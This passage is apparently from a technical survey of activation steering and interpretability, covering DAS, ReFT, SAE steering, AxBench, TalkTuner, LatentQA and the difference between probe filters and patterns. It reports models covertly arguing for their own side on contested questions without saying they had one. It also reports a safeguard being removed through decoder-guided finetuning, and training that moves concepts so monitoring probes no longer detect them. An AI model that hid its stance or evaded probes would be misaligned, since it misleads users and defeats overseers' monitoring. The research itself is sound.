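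The basic tool is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces part of the base's representation with the same part of the source's. If that part stores a variable of the algorithm the network is hypothesized to implement, the network's output should match what the algorithm would produce on the base input with that variable set to its value from the source.

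Their simplest example is a network with two neurons that computes "p and q". The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and the neurons compute

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. For the base input (0, 1), (h₁, h₂) is (−0.34, 0.94), and for the source input (1, 1), it is (0.60, 1.28). Taking p from the source should change the output to "true", but neither neuron stores p by itself. Copying only the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still "false".

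For the direction r = (0.94, 0.34), the product r·h equals the value of x₁ in both cases, 0 for the base and 1 for the source. Moving the base by one unit along r gives (0.60, 1.28). These coordinates sum to 1.88, so the network answers "true".

For several directions at once, the edit is

z' = z + Rᵀ(Rs − Rz)

where s is the source's representation and the rows of R are perpendicular directions of length one. Rz gives the base's position along those directions and Rs gives the source's. The edit replaces the first with the second and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. DAS finds R by gradient descent. It edits many pairs of inputs and adjusts R until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network itself stays frozen.

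Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to take two pairs of objects and answer "true" if the objects match within both pairs, as in (A, A, B, B), or within neither, as in (A, B, C, D). A natural algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the results. With the directions found by DAS, the network's output agreed with this algorithm in up to 100 percent of swaps. With a search through groups of whole neurons, agreement was at most 60 percent.

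They also got 100 percent for an algorithm that stores whether one word implies another (a taxi is a car, for example), tested on a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. But the directions for "implies" split almost perfectly into one set that identified the first word and another that identified the second. BERT was storing both words there and had not yet computed the relation between them. The directions for matching pairs in the first task did not split this way. An algorithm with a perfect score can therefore misdescribe what the model has computed so far.

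The scores also came from the same pairs used to find the directions. As a check, the researchers ran DAS on networks with random weights. It found nothing in small networks, but when the hidden layer was much larger than the input, it could raise agreement above chance. DAS uses the output to choose its directions, so in a large enough network it can find directions that raise agreement even if the network has learned nothing.

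*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended DAS to Alpaca. Researchers had chosen the number of directions by trial and error, but the new version learns it along with the directions.

### Training the edit itself

DAS needs a source input to supply the new values. *ReFT* (2024) replaces the source with values learned from examples of the desired behaviour. Its main version, called LoReFT, is

z' = z + Rᵀ(Wz + c − Rz)

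The only change from DAS is that Wz + c replaces Rs. Training adjusts R, W and c to make the desired responses more likely, while the language model's weights stay frozen. The edits apply at a few positions at the start and end of the prompt. LoReFT is meant to replace ordinary finetuning, and the paper compares it with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small change to the model's weights.

| Test and model | LoReFT | LoRA |
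|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions, Llama-3 8B (% correct) | 86.6 | 80.8 |
| Following instructions, Llama-2 7B (% wins against an older OpenAI model) | 85.6 | 81.5 |
| Arithmetic problems, LLaMA 7B (% correct) | 42.6 | 46.9 |

On the commonsense questions, LoReFT trained about a twenty-seventh as many parameters as LoRA. With only 1,000 examples, it reached 81.9 percent on the instruction test, about the same as LoRA with 64 times as many. It did worse at arithmetic, where the model has to write out its reasoning. The paper suggests that an edit to the prompt loses influence as the answer gets longer.

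These are good results for 2024, but we learn less about the model from them than from DAS. A DAS edit can only insert values the model computed for some other input, while a LoReFT edit can insert anything that improves the output. *ReFT* acknowledges that its edits may create new causal pathways or strengthen existing ones, and leaves it to later work to find out which. If a trained edit makes a model follow instructions, we can't conclude that the model already had an "instruction-following" variable in that place.

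### Raising one feature of a sparse autoencoder

So far, the researcher has always decided in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to list what a model represents without choosing the concepts first. An SAE has an encoder, which turns z into a long list of feature activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds z from them:

aᵢ = σ(wᵢ·z + bᵢ) and z ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here σ sets low values to zero. The SAE usually has many more features than z has entries, often 16,000 or more for a small model. Training penalises the SAE when many features are active at once, so it has to represent each input with just a few. A language model then reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a label for it, such as "references to coffee".

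To steer, researchers pick a feature by its label and add its decoder vector to z as the model writes:

z' = z + αdᵢ

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses this edit, with α fixed at 5. The other common method is to clamp the feature, which means setting its activation to a chosen value c. If the rest of z stays the same, clamping is equivalent to adding (c − aᵢ)dᵢ, so the change is smaller when the feature is already active. Anthropic used clamping to make a version of its Claude model talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge.

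Each feature thus has two vectors, wᵢ for reading and dᵢ for writing. Its label usually comes from texts in which the feature was active, so it describes the reading side. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) is about features whose labels describe when they activate but not what happens when someone raises their activation.

### Directions designed for both jobs

Some methods were designed from the start for both reading and steering. *Representation Engineering* (2023) introduced one called linear artificial tomography (LAT). LAT pairs up the representations of many texts, subtracts one representation in each pair from the other, and scales each difference to length one. The LAT direction is the one along which these differences vary most. A researcher can then measure how far a new representation z lies along this direction, or push z in that direction.

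The more common choice is a contrastive vector. The researcher collects pairs of texts that differ mainly in one respect and subtracts the model's mean representation of one set from its mean representation of the other. The original method used only the last word of each text. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) got much better steering by averaging over all the words, since the relevant information could be anywhere in the text.

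The two groups of representations can also come from two versions of a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model before and after finetuning on a narrow subject. The difference between their representations reveals that subject, even on the first few words of random text. The researchers use steering to interpret this difference. When they add it to the model's representations, the model writes text that resembles the finetuning data.

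Steering can also help test tools that describe a model's representations in words, by supplying a known correct answer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds the contrastive vector for a known concept to the representations of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, and checks whether the tool's description mentions the concept. The researchers had to leave out xylophones because the xylophone vector didn't make Qwen talk about them.

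### AxBench: reading and steering on the same concepts

The number of methods made it hard to choose one. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared a dozen of them on the same 500 concepts, taken from the labels of SAE features, in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Most of the methods that learn from examples used 144 short texts per concept, half with the concept and half without.

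In the reading test, a method has to identify which new texts contain the concept. Some of the texts without it are deliberately confusing, for example because they use a related word in a different sense. The score is AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it toward the concept. A language model gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer that includes the concept but ignores the instruction gets zero, while scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its results on the other half.

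They also added two baselines that don't edit z. One was finetuning, including LoRA. The other was prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction to include the concept and the researchers put it before the user's request.

| Method | Reading (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
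| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by reading score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

(For reading, "prompting" means asking a language model whether the text contains the concept.)

Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but close to the worst for steering. The two SAE results also show that better detection doesn't guarantee better steering. Wu and colleagues first used the feature whose label had supplied the concept, then tried the feature that best separated the training texts. The change raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

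The reading test may be too easy to reveal much about a model. A classifier that only counts words in the text, without using z, scored 0.914. Differences in writing style may also have raised scores, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained the concept, while the Gemma model under test wrote the ordinary texts that didn't. The confusing texts, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote, would limit that advantage at test time but not during training.

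ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, came closest to both detecting concepts and steering well. It learns a single vector w for each concept. It measures the concept at each word as ReLU(z·w), then multiplies w by the average of the highest readings in the text and adds the result to z. Training makes texts with the concept more likely and penalises readings outside the top few. On one layer of the smaller model, ReFT-r1 nearly matched prompting (0.633 against 0.698). On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.07, compared with 0.63 for ReFT-r1 at its better layer. The larger model was much better at following written instructions but hardly easier to steer with a vector.

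The SAEs' scores depend partly on the quality of their feature labels. If a feature labelled "coffee" responds to beans, steering with it pushes the model toward beans and lowers the SAE's score. The other methods learn from examples written to match the label, so the mistake doesn't hurt them. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain some of the SAEs' low scores. But bad labels would also mislead someone who wants to steer a model by picking features from a list.

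Even prompting scored less than half of the available points. Many of the labels describe specific words or bits of code, which are hard to work naturally into an answer about something else.

### Judging explanations by what they can change

Bhalla and colleagues started from a similar worry, that people were judging explanation tools by a few impressive examples. They argue that if a tool labels a number in z "yoga", raising that number should make the model write about yoga.

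Besides SAEs, probes and contrastive vectors, Bhalla and colleagues tested two tools that AxBench left out. The logit lens multiplies a representation from the middle of the model by the matrix the model uses at the end to score every word in its vocabulary as a possible next word. The resulting scores show what the model would predict if it stopped there. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. Both tools could only read representations, so Bhalla and colleagues added a way to edit them. They raised the chosen word's score above all the others, then used an approximate inverse of the matrix to turn the scores back into a representation.

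The experiments tested ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco, on four models from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. The 210 prompts were open-ended ("What is your favorite dad joke?"), so that almost any topic could fit. An edit counted as successful if the topic appeared in the next 30 words or word-pieces. Another language model rated how coherent the text was, and its ratings correlated well with people's.

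Of the tools tested, the lenses generally did best on all four models. The logit lens succeeded around 50 percent of the time and the tuned lens around 60 percent, while keeping the text about as coherent as normal. Probes and contrastive vectors needed much larger edits, although every probe had classified its training and test sentences perfectly. ReFT-r1, available only for Gemma-2-2B, was competitive with the lenses on that model. Prompting beat every tool at combining success with coherence.

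I don't think the lenses' lead proves that they give the best explanations, because their edits are expressed directly in terms of the words the model is about to produce, and the test checks whether a particular word appears. The lenses' directions were also almost perpendicular to those from SAEs, probes and contrastive vectors, even when all the edits succeeded. Apparently a model can be made to mention yoga in several ways, so success with one of them doesn't show that the model normally comes to mention it the same way.

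No tool worked consistently across models on three broader targets (religious language, gendered language and writing in French). Some outputs were grammatical but absurd, such as "the piano is actually a Christian Muslim". The logit lens didn't apply to French, because a language isn't a word in the vocabulary. Prompting was usually best here too, especially for French.

### The ranking in 2026

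Beaglehole, Belkin and colleagues make the strongest case for using the same directions to monitor and steer models. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, they extract a linear direction for each of hundreds of concepts and use it to steer open models and to detect unwanted output such as hallucinations and toxic text. Their detectors were more accurate than language models that judged the output directly, and in some cases steering improved a model's abilities more than prompting did. According to UC San Diego, the researchers also found newer and larger models easier to steer, but they couldn't test closed models such as Claude.

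That seems to contradict AxBench, where vectors worked about equally well on the larger and smaller models. But AxBench compared only two sizes and measured whether a model could fit an arbitrary topic into an unrelated answer. A method could easily be poor at that and still be good at changing a model's language or making it refuse fewer requests.

Researchers also disagree about how well SAEs steer models compared with simple baselines. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), subtitled "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines", is a direct response to AxBench. It uses AxBench's ratings on Gemma-2-9B, with labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) improves steering by combining features with similar representations, which suggests that raising a single feature doesn't make full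 use of what an SAE has learned.

These papers are hard to combine into one ranking because they score steering differently. AxBench chooses a steering strength on one set of instructions and tests it on another. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tries five strengths for each feature and reports the best score, as a measure of what the feature could achieve. If the judge's ratings vary at random, that score will overstate how well the feature works. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same strength for every feature, which puts features that need a higher or lower strength at a disadvantage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a suite that evaluates steering methods on several dimensions instead of one.

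For now, prompting is the best way to make a model write about a topic it wouldn't refuse. Among methods that edit z, trained edits work best. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) still treats LoReFT as a competitive baseline on AxBench. The difference of means is the best of the simple directions, and SAEs may do better or worse depending on the labels and how features are chosen. Most of this evidence comes from testing models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on topics they wouldn't refuse. It provides little information about cases where a model ignores the prompt, when another way to control it would be most useful.

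Larger models can also recover from an edit. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B toward body positions while it was answering a maths question. The model sometimes went off topic and then corrected itself, much as Othello-GPT put back the disc that researchers had changed. McKenzie and Pepper's team hasn't tested whether the model would also correct itself when steered toward harmful content.

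## Systems that show internal features and let people set them

Researchers can tune the strength of an edit for each concept, as AxBench does. Someone chatting with a language model can't, so besides the edit, an interface for them needs a readout of what the model currently represents, a setting they can change without knowing about layers or strengths, and a check that the setting changed the model's behaviour. The check is the hardest part, because an edit can change the readout without changing the behaviour.

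### TalkTuner

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype that puts a panel beside a chat window. The panel shows the chatbot's "user model", its internal representation of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A user who disagrees with a value can pin a different one, and the system then steers the chatbot toward it. As in the human-assisted decision-making problem, the person supplies a fact and the network still produces the output.

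The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on conversations in which language models had played users whose age, gender and other attributes were known. They trained one set of probes to read the chatbot's representation of these attributes and another to set it, at different positions in the text.

The reading probes use the representation at the last word-piece of an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", added to the end of the conversation. The model is about to name the user's age at that point, so it is a good place to look for that information. A normal chat doesn't include the added sentence, so the control probes use the last word-piece of the user's own message, where the chatbot is about to start its answer. To apply a setting, the system adds a multiple of the control probe's weight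 vector to the chatbot's representations while the chatbot writes its answer.

To test the settings, the researchers wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might reasonably depend on it, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the edits changed the answers as intended.

| | Reading probes | Control probes |
|---|---|---|
| Position used in training | End of an added sentence about the user | End of the user's message |
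| Accuracy at reading the attribute | Slightly higher | Slightly lower |
| Answers changed, range over the four attributes (%) | 80 to 93 | 93 to 100 |

With 30 questions, these ranges correspond to 24 to 28 changed answers for the reading probes and 28 to 30 for the control probes. A gap of a few questions on one attribute could be chance, but the control probes did at least as well on all four. The control probes were therefore better at changing the model's answers, even though they were slightly less accurate at reading the attributes. The geometry of the two directions may explain part of that.

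Even the reading probes steered well here, whereas linear probes were close to the worst steering method in AxBench. But the tasks were very different. A user's age is obviously useful for recommending a holiday, whereas AxBench steered models to mention arbitrary topics that were of no use in their answers.

The settings also exposed behaviour users might not like. When asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot offered direct flights if the user's socioeconomic status was set to high, but not if it was set to low. The same flights exist whatever the passenger's income, although a cheaper suggestion may be helpful. Without the panel, users would have no reason to suspect that someone else gets a different answer.

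Chen and colleagues then asked 19 people to chat with the system. The participants liked seeing the chatbot's internal state, used it to find biased behaviour, and felt more in control. These results are encouraging for a prototype, but feeling in control is weak evidence that the settings work, since a slider that changed only the display might produce some of that feeling too. The 30-question tests are better evidence.

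Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found similar linear directions for the user model in several open models. They measured how cues about a user change these representations and how those changes affect the answers. The user model influenced the output in every model they tested.

### What the readout should match

A probe's output can be hard to interpret even when the probe works. *What Gives You Away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replicated TalkTuner's probes on another model. The gender probe gave a neutral message a 0.94 probability of coming from a man. "Dad of three" raised this to 0.996, and "mum of three" lowered it to 0.50.

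Before the sigmoid function, those three scores are 2.75, 5.5 and 0, so the two phrases had equal and opposite effects. The word "mum" did move the probe's score toward female, but the score started so far on the male side that it only reached the middle. A user who had just mentioned being a mother and saw "50 percent male" on a dashboard would probably think the dashboard was broken.

If a chatbot treats a woman as a man, a dashboard meant to reveal the chatbot's assumptions should show "male", but a probe trained on users' true genders learns to output "female". In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the AI research institute Transluce therefore count what they call the model's revealed belief as the correct reading. They ask the model follow-up questions whose answers depend on the attribute, and another language model infers what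 the first model assumed. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that they live in Japan.

Revealed beliefs also depend on the follow-up question. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. For real conversations, they found that only requests for a mock Wikipedia infobox and a mock obituary worked well for gender in the 8-billion-parameter model. They kept a conversation only if both indicated the same gender. They found no suitable requests for the 70-billion-parameter model or for any other attribute.

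### Asking questions about a representation

TalkTuner needs a new probe for every attribute it shows. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) instead train a single decoder to answer questions in ordinary language about a model's representations. The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its input is a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question, and the researchers replace the placeholders' representations with ones from the middle of the original model.

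Each training prompt puts an instruction before a request, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" The decoder learns to answer questions, such as how the assistant will speak, from saved representations of the prompt. It often gets only the representations of the request, because otherwise it could just read the word "pirate" from the instruction. These representations still carry traces of the instruction because attention has brought information forward from it. The full training set has 16,732 examples of goals, personas and facts.

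In 92 percent of cases, the decoder correctly identified which scientist Llama-3-8B was imitating, from a list of 25 who were not in its training data. It also did better than linear probes on five of six kinds of factual question. For instance, given the representation of a phrase that refers to a country, it named the country's currency 86.9 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 percent for a probe.

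That last comparison doesn't show that the original model had represented anything about currency. The decoder is a language model that has already learned which countries use the euro, so it only has to detect "Italy" in the representation. Fel and colleagues warn that the reports of language-model readers in general can reflect the reader's own knowledge. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder may also make things up, since nobody has the true description of a representation to compare its output with.

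The decoder can also supply an edit. The user writes a question and the answer they want, and the gradient shows how to change z to make that answer more likely:

z' = z + η∇ log p(answer | z, question)

Here p is the probability the decoder gives to the answer, and η is the step size. This is Tucker and colleagues' update with a language model in place of the small probe. In practice, Pan and colleagues use the gradient to update the original model's weights, so they finetune the model rather than edit its representations.

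One test of this method used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they express a stereotype. Llama originally assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped version in 64.3 percent of pairs. Training it with the decoder to be "an unbiased person" lowered this to 60.9 percent, while prompting it to be unbiased raised it to 67.9 percent. An ordinary finetuning method that learns from preferred and rejected texts reached 61.7 percent, too close to the decoder's result to say which worked better. The decoder's effect was modest, but it was measured without using the decoder. The same method can also remove safeguards. In another test, the model initially refused all 30 dangerous requests, but it gave harmful answers to all of them after being trained toward the persona of a malicious expert.

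A decoder gives no reasons for its answers, which makes them hard to check. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) use an encoder to pick the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts at each word-piece, and the decoder sees only those concepts and the question. An automated system writes a description of each concept based on texts that activate it. On questions about a user's gender or age, this decoder eventually matched one that saw the full representation.

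When Llama refused a harmful request, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder cited legal liability. The researchers checked the list and found that concepts related to liability were active. A user can therefore trace the decoder's answer to specific concepts, but their being active doesn't establish whether liability influenced the refusal. The lists can also be cryptic. In one example, the model assumed the user was a man, and the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

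### One layer to read, every layer to steer

Choi and colleagues trained LatentQA decoders on user models and tested reading and steering separately. On Llama-3.1-8B, they compared a decoder that received representations only from layer 15, about halfway through the model, with one that received them from every layer.

Neither design was clearly better for reading the model's internal features. On a set of real conversations, the decoders correctly predicted the gender the model had assumed in 73 percent of cases, and the user's actual gender in 61 percent. Asking the model for the user's gender gave the right answer 56 percent of the time. The decoders also predicted the model's assumption better than linear probes trained on users' true genders, which supports the case for training on revealed beliefs.

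To steer the model, the researchers wrote ten questions with the desired answers, took 20 gradient steps on the representations, and put the edited representations back into the model. The model's behaviour usually changed to match the new value with the all-layer decoder, but changed much less with the one-layer decoder, even though its readout changed about as convincingly.

An edit at one layer may fail because other layers hold the same information, much as edits to Othello-GPT lasted only when the researchers repeated them at later layers. The all-layer edits could also change far more numbers in the same 20 steps, so they may have worked partly for that reason and not only because the decoder was better. Editing every layer didn't always work, though. A third decoder, which used the keys and values that each layer's attention computes, read the model's representations about as well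 as the others but steered the model about as badly as the one-layer version.

The training data also mattered. Decoders trained on the original LatentQA data read users' self-descriptions almost perfectly, better than those trained on user models, but were worse at steering on the same descriptions. The steering tests had at most ten examples for each pair of old and new values, so the exact ranking may not hold. Still, a developer who chose a decoder by its reading score could easily choose one that steers badly.

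### Checking an edit with the probe that made it

The one-layer decoder would make a misleading dashboard. A user changes "female" to "male", the display changes to "male", and the chatbot goes on answering much as before. With a linear probe, as in the driving-agent example, the display is certain to change. If the system adds αw to z, the probe's new score is

w·(z + αw) + b = w·z + b + α‖w‖²

The last term is positive for any positive α, so a large enough α will push the probe's probability for the new value close to 1, whatever the rest of the network does. The probe's output after such an edit therefore doesn't show whether the edit worked. Gradient steps through a decoder have the same flaw, because the search selects z' to make the decoder produce the desired answer.

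Even the all-layer decoder showed some of this. Its readout switched to the new value almost at once, but the model's behaviour changed gradually over the 20 steps, so stopping as soon as the readout looked right would have left the behaviour only partly changed.

A separate reading probe helps somewhat. If it reads from a later position than the one edited, as TalkTuner's would, its output changes only if the network carries the edit forward. Canby and colleagues used a second set of probes trained on separate data for a similar reason. But two probes trained on the same labels can miss the same things, and both can respond to information that the model doesn't use.

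The best way to check an edit is to judge the model's behaviour with something that wasn't used to choose the edit. TalkTuner used GPT-4 for this, and Transluce used revealed beliefs. The test questions also matter. For gender, Choi and colleagues started a Wikipedia infobox with "gender =" and measured how likely the model was to write the new value, which is close to asking for the attribute directly. Asking the model what to wear to a wedding would be a harder test of whether the change affects ordinary answers.

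They also ran the check in reverse, using edits that did not come from the decoder. They traced which neurons contributed to an answer and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They then increased the activity of one country's neurons while the model processed a message that pointed to a different country. As the model became more likely to answer with the country whose neurons were more active, the decoder's readout shifted roughly in step, although the decoder had not been trained on such edits.

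The one-layer decoder tracked these edits as well as the all-layer decoder did. It measured changes made by other means well, but was unreliable for changes made with the decoder itself. A dashboard could therefore still use it as a readout, as long as the dashboard applied the settings by another method and the developer checked them against the model's behaviour.

### A probe that decides when to steer

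A system can also read a model's internal features and set them without a person involved. In November 2026, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues tested using a probe to control when a model is steered, in *Advising or Convincing?*. They forced models to pick a side on contested questions, such as whether to report fraud despite a confidentiality agreement. They then started a new conversation in which a user leaned one way and asked for help thinking the question through. The models often argued for their own side without saying that they had one.

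In three open models, a linear probe could detect, before the reply began, whether the model agreed with the user. The steering direction was the difference of means between cases of agreement and disagreement, and the edit, applied at two layers, pushed the model away from the side it had picked. Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to 4 without being told which replies were steered. Positive scores favoured the side the model had picked. Steering moved Qwen3.8-27B's average score from 1.29 to −1.76, while a push of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect.

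That push was too strong for one of the models, Ministral 14B. About half of its replies came out garbled, and the researchers left those out of the results. At half the strength, they kept 96 percent of its replies, and the average still moved in the same direction.

In the closed-loop version, the probe reads the representation at the end of the prompt, and the system steers the model only if the probe predicts that the model disagrees with the user. The hit rate is the share of real disagreements that trigger steering. The false-steer rate is the share of agreements that trigger it.

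| Model | Hit rate (%) | False-steer rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 77 | 26 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 51 | 34 |

Each question appears twice, once with a user on each side, so agreement and disagreement are about equally common. Given 100 conversations that need steering and 100 that don't, Muse's probe would steer 51 of the first group and 34 of the second, so 40 percent of its interventions would be mistakes. For Qwen, the figure is about 21 percent. These rates come from the same data used to fit the probes, so they would probably be worse in new conversations.

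Pradhan and colleagues also didn't run the loop live. They let the probe choose between replies from earlier runs with and without steering. The steered runs had used the correct label to set the direction of each push. So when the probe wrongly detects disagreement, the reply it selects seems to have been pushed away from the user's view, whereas a live system would push it further toward that view. The experiment shows that the probe often picks the right conversations, but it's a poor guide to the effects of the probe's mistakes.

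Another of their tests illustrates the verification problem. They asked the models to argue for an assigned side and applied the same edit at full strength. The replies hardly changed, although the edit moved the representations along the same direction as before. The models seem to use this signal when they give advice but not when they argue an assigned side. A dashboard connected to the probe would show a successful change in both cases.

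It is also debatable whether anyone should want this setting. When steering removes a model's disagreement, the model goes along with the user. That may be welcome when the user is choosing software, but less so when an executive is leaning toward using a competitor's confidential information. The researchers don't say which behaviour is better, but they recommend that models disclose their own position when it shapes their advice.

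Verification becomes harder if a developer trains the model against the probe, penalising the model whenever the probe detects an unwanted concept. Training can lower the penalty by changing what the model does or by changing the representations so that the probe no longer detects the concept. In November 2026, Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, found that which of these happens depends partly on whether gradients flow through the probe's score. When they did, the original probe became much worse at detecting the concept, even where the unwanted behaviour had also declined. When the researchers used the score only as a reward and blocked its gradient, the original probe remained largely reliable. In most settings, a new linear probe fitted to the trained model could still find the concept, so the concept had usually moved within the representations rather than disappeared.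 A low reading from the old probe is therefore poor evidence that such training worked, and the developer needs to refit the probe and test the behaviour separately.

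## Why the best reading direction may be a poor writing direction

Long before AxBench found that linear probes work well for reading but poorly for steering, neuroscientists ran into a similar problem. They often trained linear classifiers to tell from brain recordings what a person was doing, then took the sensors with the largest weights as evidence of where in the brain the related activity occurred. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that these weights can indicate the wrong location.

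A classifier may give weight to a sensor just to cancel noise. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best classifier gives both sensors weights of equal size, even though the second contains no brain signal. In another example, the best classifier gives a sensor with no information about the task twice the weight of the sensor that has it.

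A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient only has to read the patient's intention accurately, so it can use a classifier's weights even if they don't show where the signal is. But a surgeon who used those weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish the weights, which they call a filter, from the pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears at each sensor. Editing a representation is more like the surgery, because the edit has to change the right thing and not just detect it.

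### Deriving the filter and the pattern

Let T be 1 when an example has the concept and −1 when it doesn't, with half of the examples in each group. Let Δ be the difference between the two groups' means of z, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of z. We shift z to have mean zero overall, which simplifies the algebra.

The pattern comes from predicting z from T. For each entry of z, find the multiple of T that fits it best in the least-squares sense. That multiple is the average of zᵢT divided by the average of T², which is 1. Half of the examples contribute z and the other half contribute −z, so the average of zT is half the difference of means:

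a = E[zT] = ½Δ

The filter comes from predicting T from z. A least-squares probe chooses w to minimise the average of (T − w·z)². At the minimum the gradient is zero, so E[z(T − w·z)] = 0. Rearranging gives Σw = E[zT], and therefore

w = ½Σ⁻¹Δ

Fel and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix because they needed to choose a direction for training. The two vectors are guaranteed to point the same way only if every entry of z varies by the same amount and no two entries are correlated, which is very unlikely in a trained network. The derivation also shows that multiplying a filter by Σ gives the pattern, a conversion Haufe and colleagues recommend for interpreting linear classifiers.

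Most probes in this field use logistic regression instead of least squares. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression finds the same direction as least squares given enough data. Otherwise the formula for w is only an approximation.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose z has two entries, z₁ = T + n and z₂ = n, where n is noise unrelated to T, with variance 4. Having the concept raises the average of z₁ by 2 and does not change the average of z₂, so Δ = (2, 0) and the pattern points along (1, 0). The entries have variances 5 and 4 and covariance 4, so the formula gives w = (1, −1).

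The filter recovers the concept exactly, since z₁ − z₂ = T. Reading along the pattern uses only z₁, where the noise often hides the concept. If n is normally distributed, the sign of z₁ matches T only 69 percent of the time.

The result of writing, unlike that of reading, depends on what the later layers compute from z. The table shows how much a step of length one in each direction changes four possible quantities.

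| Quantity the later layers use | Step along the filter | Step along the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₂ | 0 | 1 |
| z₁ | 0.71 | 1 |
| z₁ − z₂ | 1.41 | 1 |
| z₂ | −0.71 | 0 |

If the later layers use z₁ + z₂, an edit of any size along the filter has no effect on them, even though the probe registers a complete change. If they use z₁ − z₂, the filter has more effect per unit of length than the pattern. In general, if the later layers compute r·z, a step of length one has the most effect when it points along r. A researcher can calculate the filter and the pattern without knowing anything about the later layers, so neither can be the best choice for every r.

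One advantage of the pattern Δ over the filter is that adding it is guaranteed to change any linear quantity the later layers use by the same amount as the concept does on average. If that quantity is r·z, adding Δ changes it by r·Δ, which is the difference between the average value of r·z with the concept and its average without.

An example that lacks the concept has z = (−1 + n, n). Adding (1, −1) raises the probe's output from −1 to 1 and gives (n, n − 1), the vector the network would compute for an example that has the concept but whose noise is lower by 1. So the edit changes both the concept and the noise, and the two changes cancel in z₁ + z₂, which equals T + 2n. Adding (2, 0) instead changes only the concept. In a real model, n might be another property, such as how formal the text is, so an edit along the filter could change that too.

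The same problem applies to the gradient update used to correct agents, because with a linear probe that update moves z along w. It also helps explain why INLP needs so many rounds to erase a property. In this example, projecting out the filter turns both entries into T/2 + n, from which a new probe can still read the concept with better than chance accuracy. Projecting out the pattern leaves (0, n), which contains no information about the concept.

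### Directions in between

A family of directions lies between the filter and the pattern. Fel and colleagues describe each direction by the squared correlation R² between the concept and z's position along that direction, and by the variance V of z along it. The filter maximizes R², while the difference of means maximizes the product of R² and V.

| Direction in the example | R² | V | R² × V |
|---|---|---|---|
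| Filter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pattern | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |

The filter finds a direction in which z barely varies except when the concept changes. Fel and colleagues explore the range between the filter and the difference of means by maximising R² × V^γ, which gives the filter at γ = 0 and the difference of means at γ = 1. Values of γ above 1 favour directions in which z varies a lot for any reason.

They tested this on the photos of land birds and water birds in which the background always matched the type of bird. They trained classifiers on a vision model's frozen representations, penalised them for relying on a chosen background direction, and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Penalising the filter direction gave an accuracy of about 61 percent for a linear classifier and 63 percent for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased and levelled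 off when γ was between 1 and 2. Penalising the difference of means brought accuracy above 94 percent.

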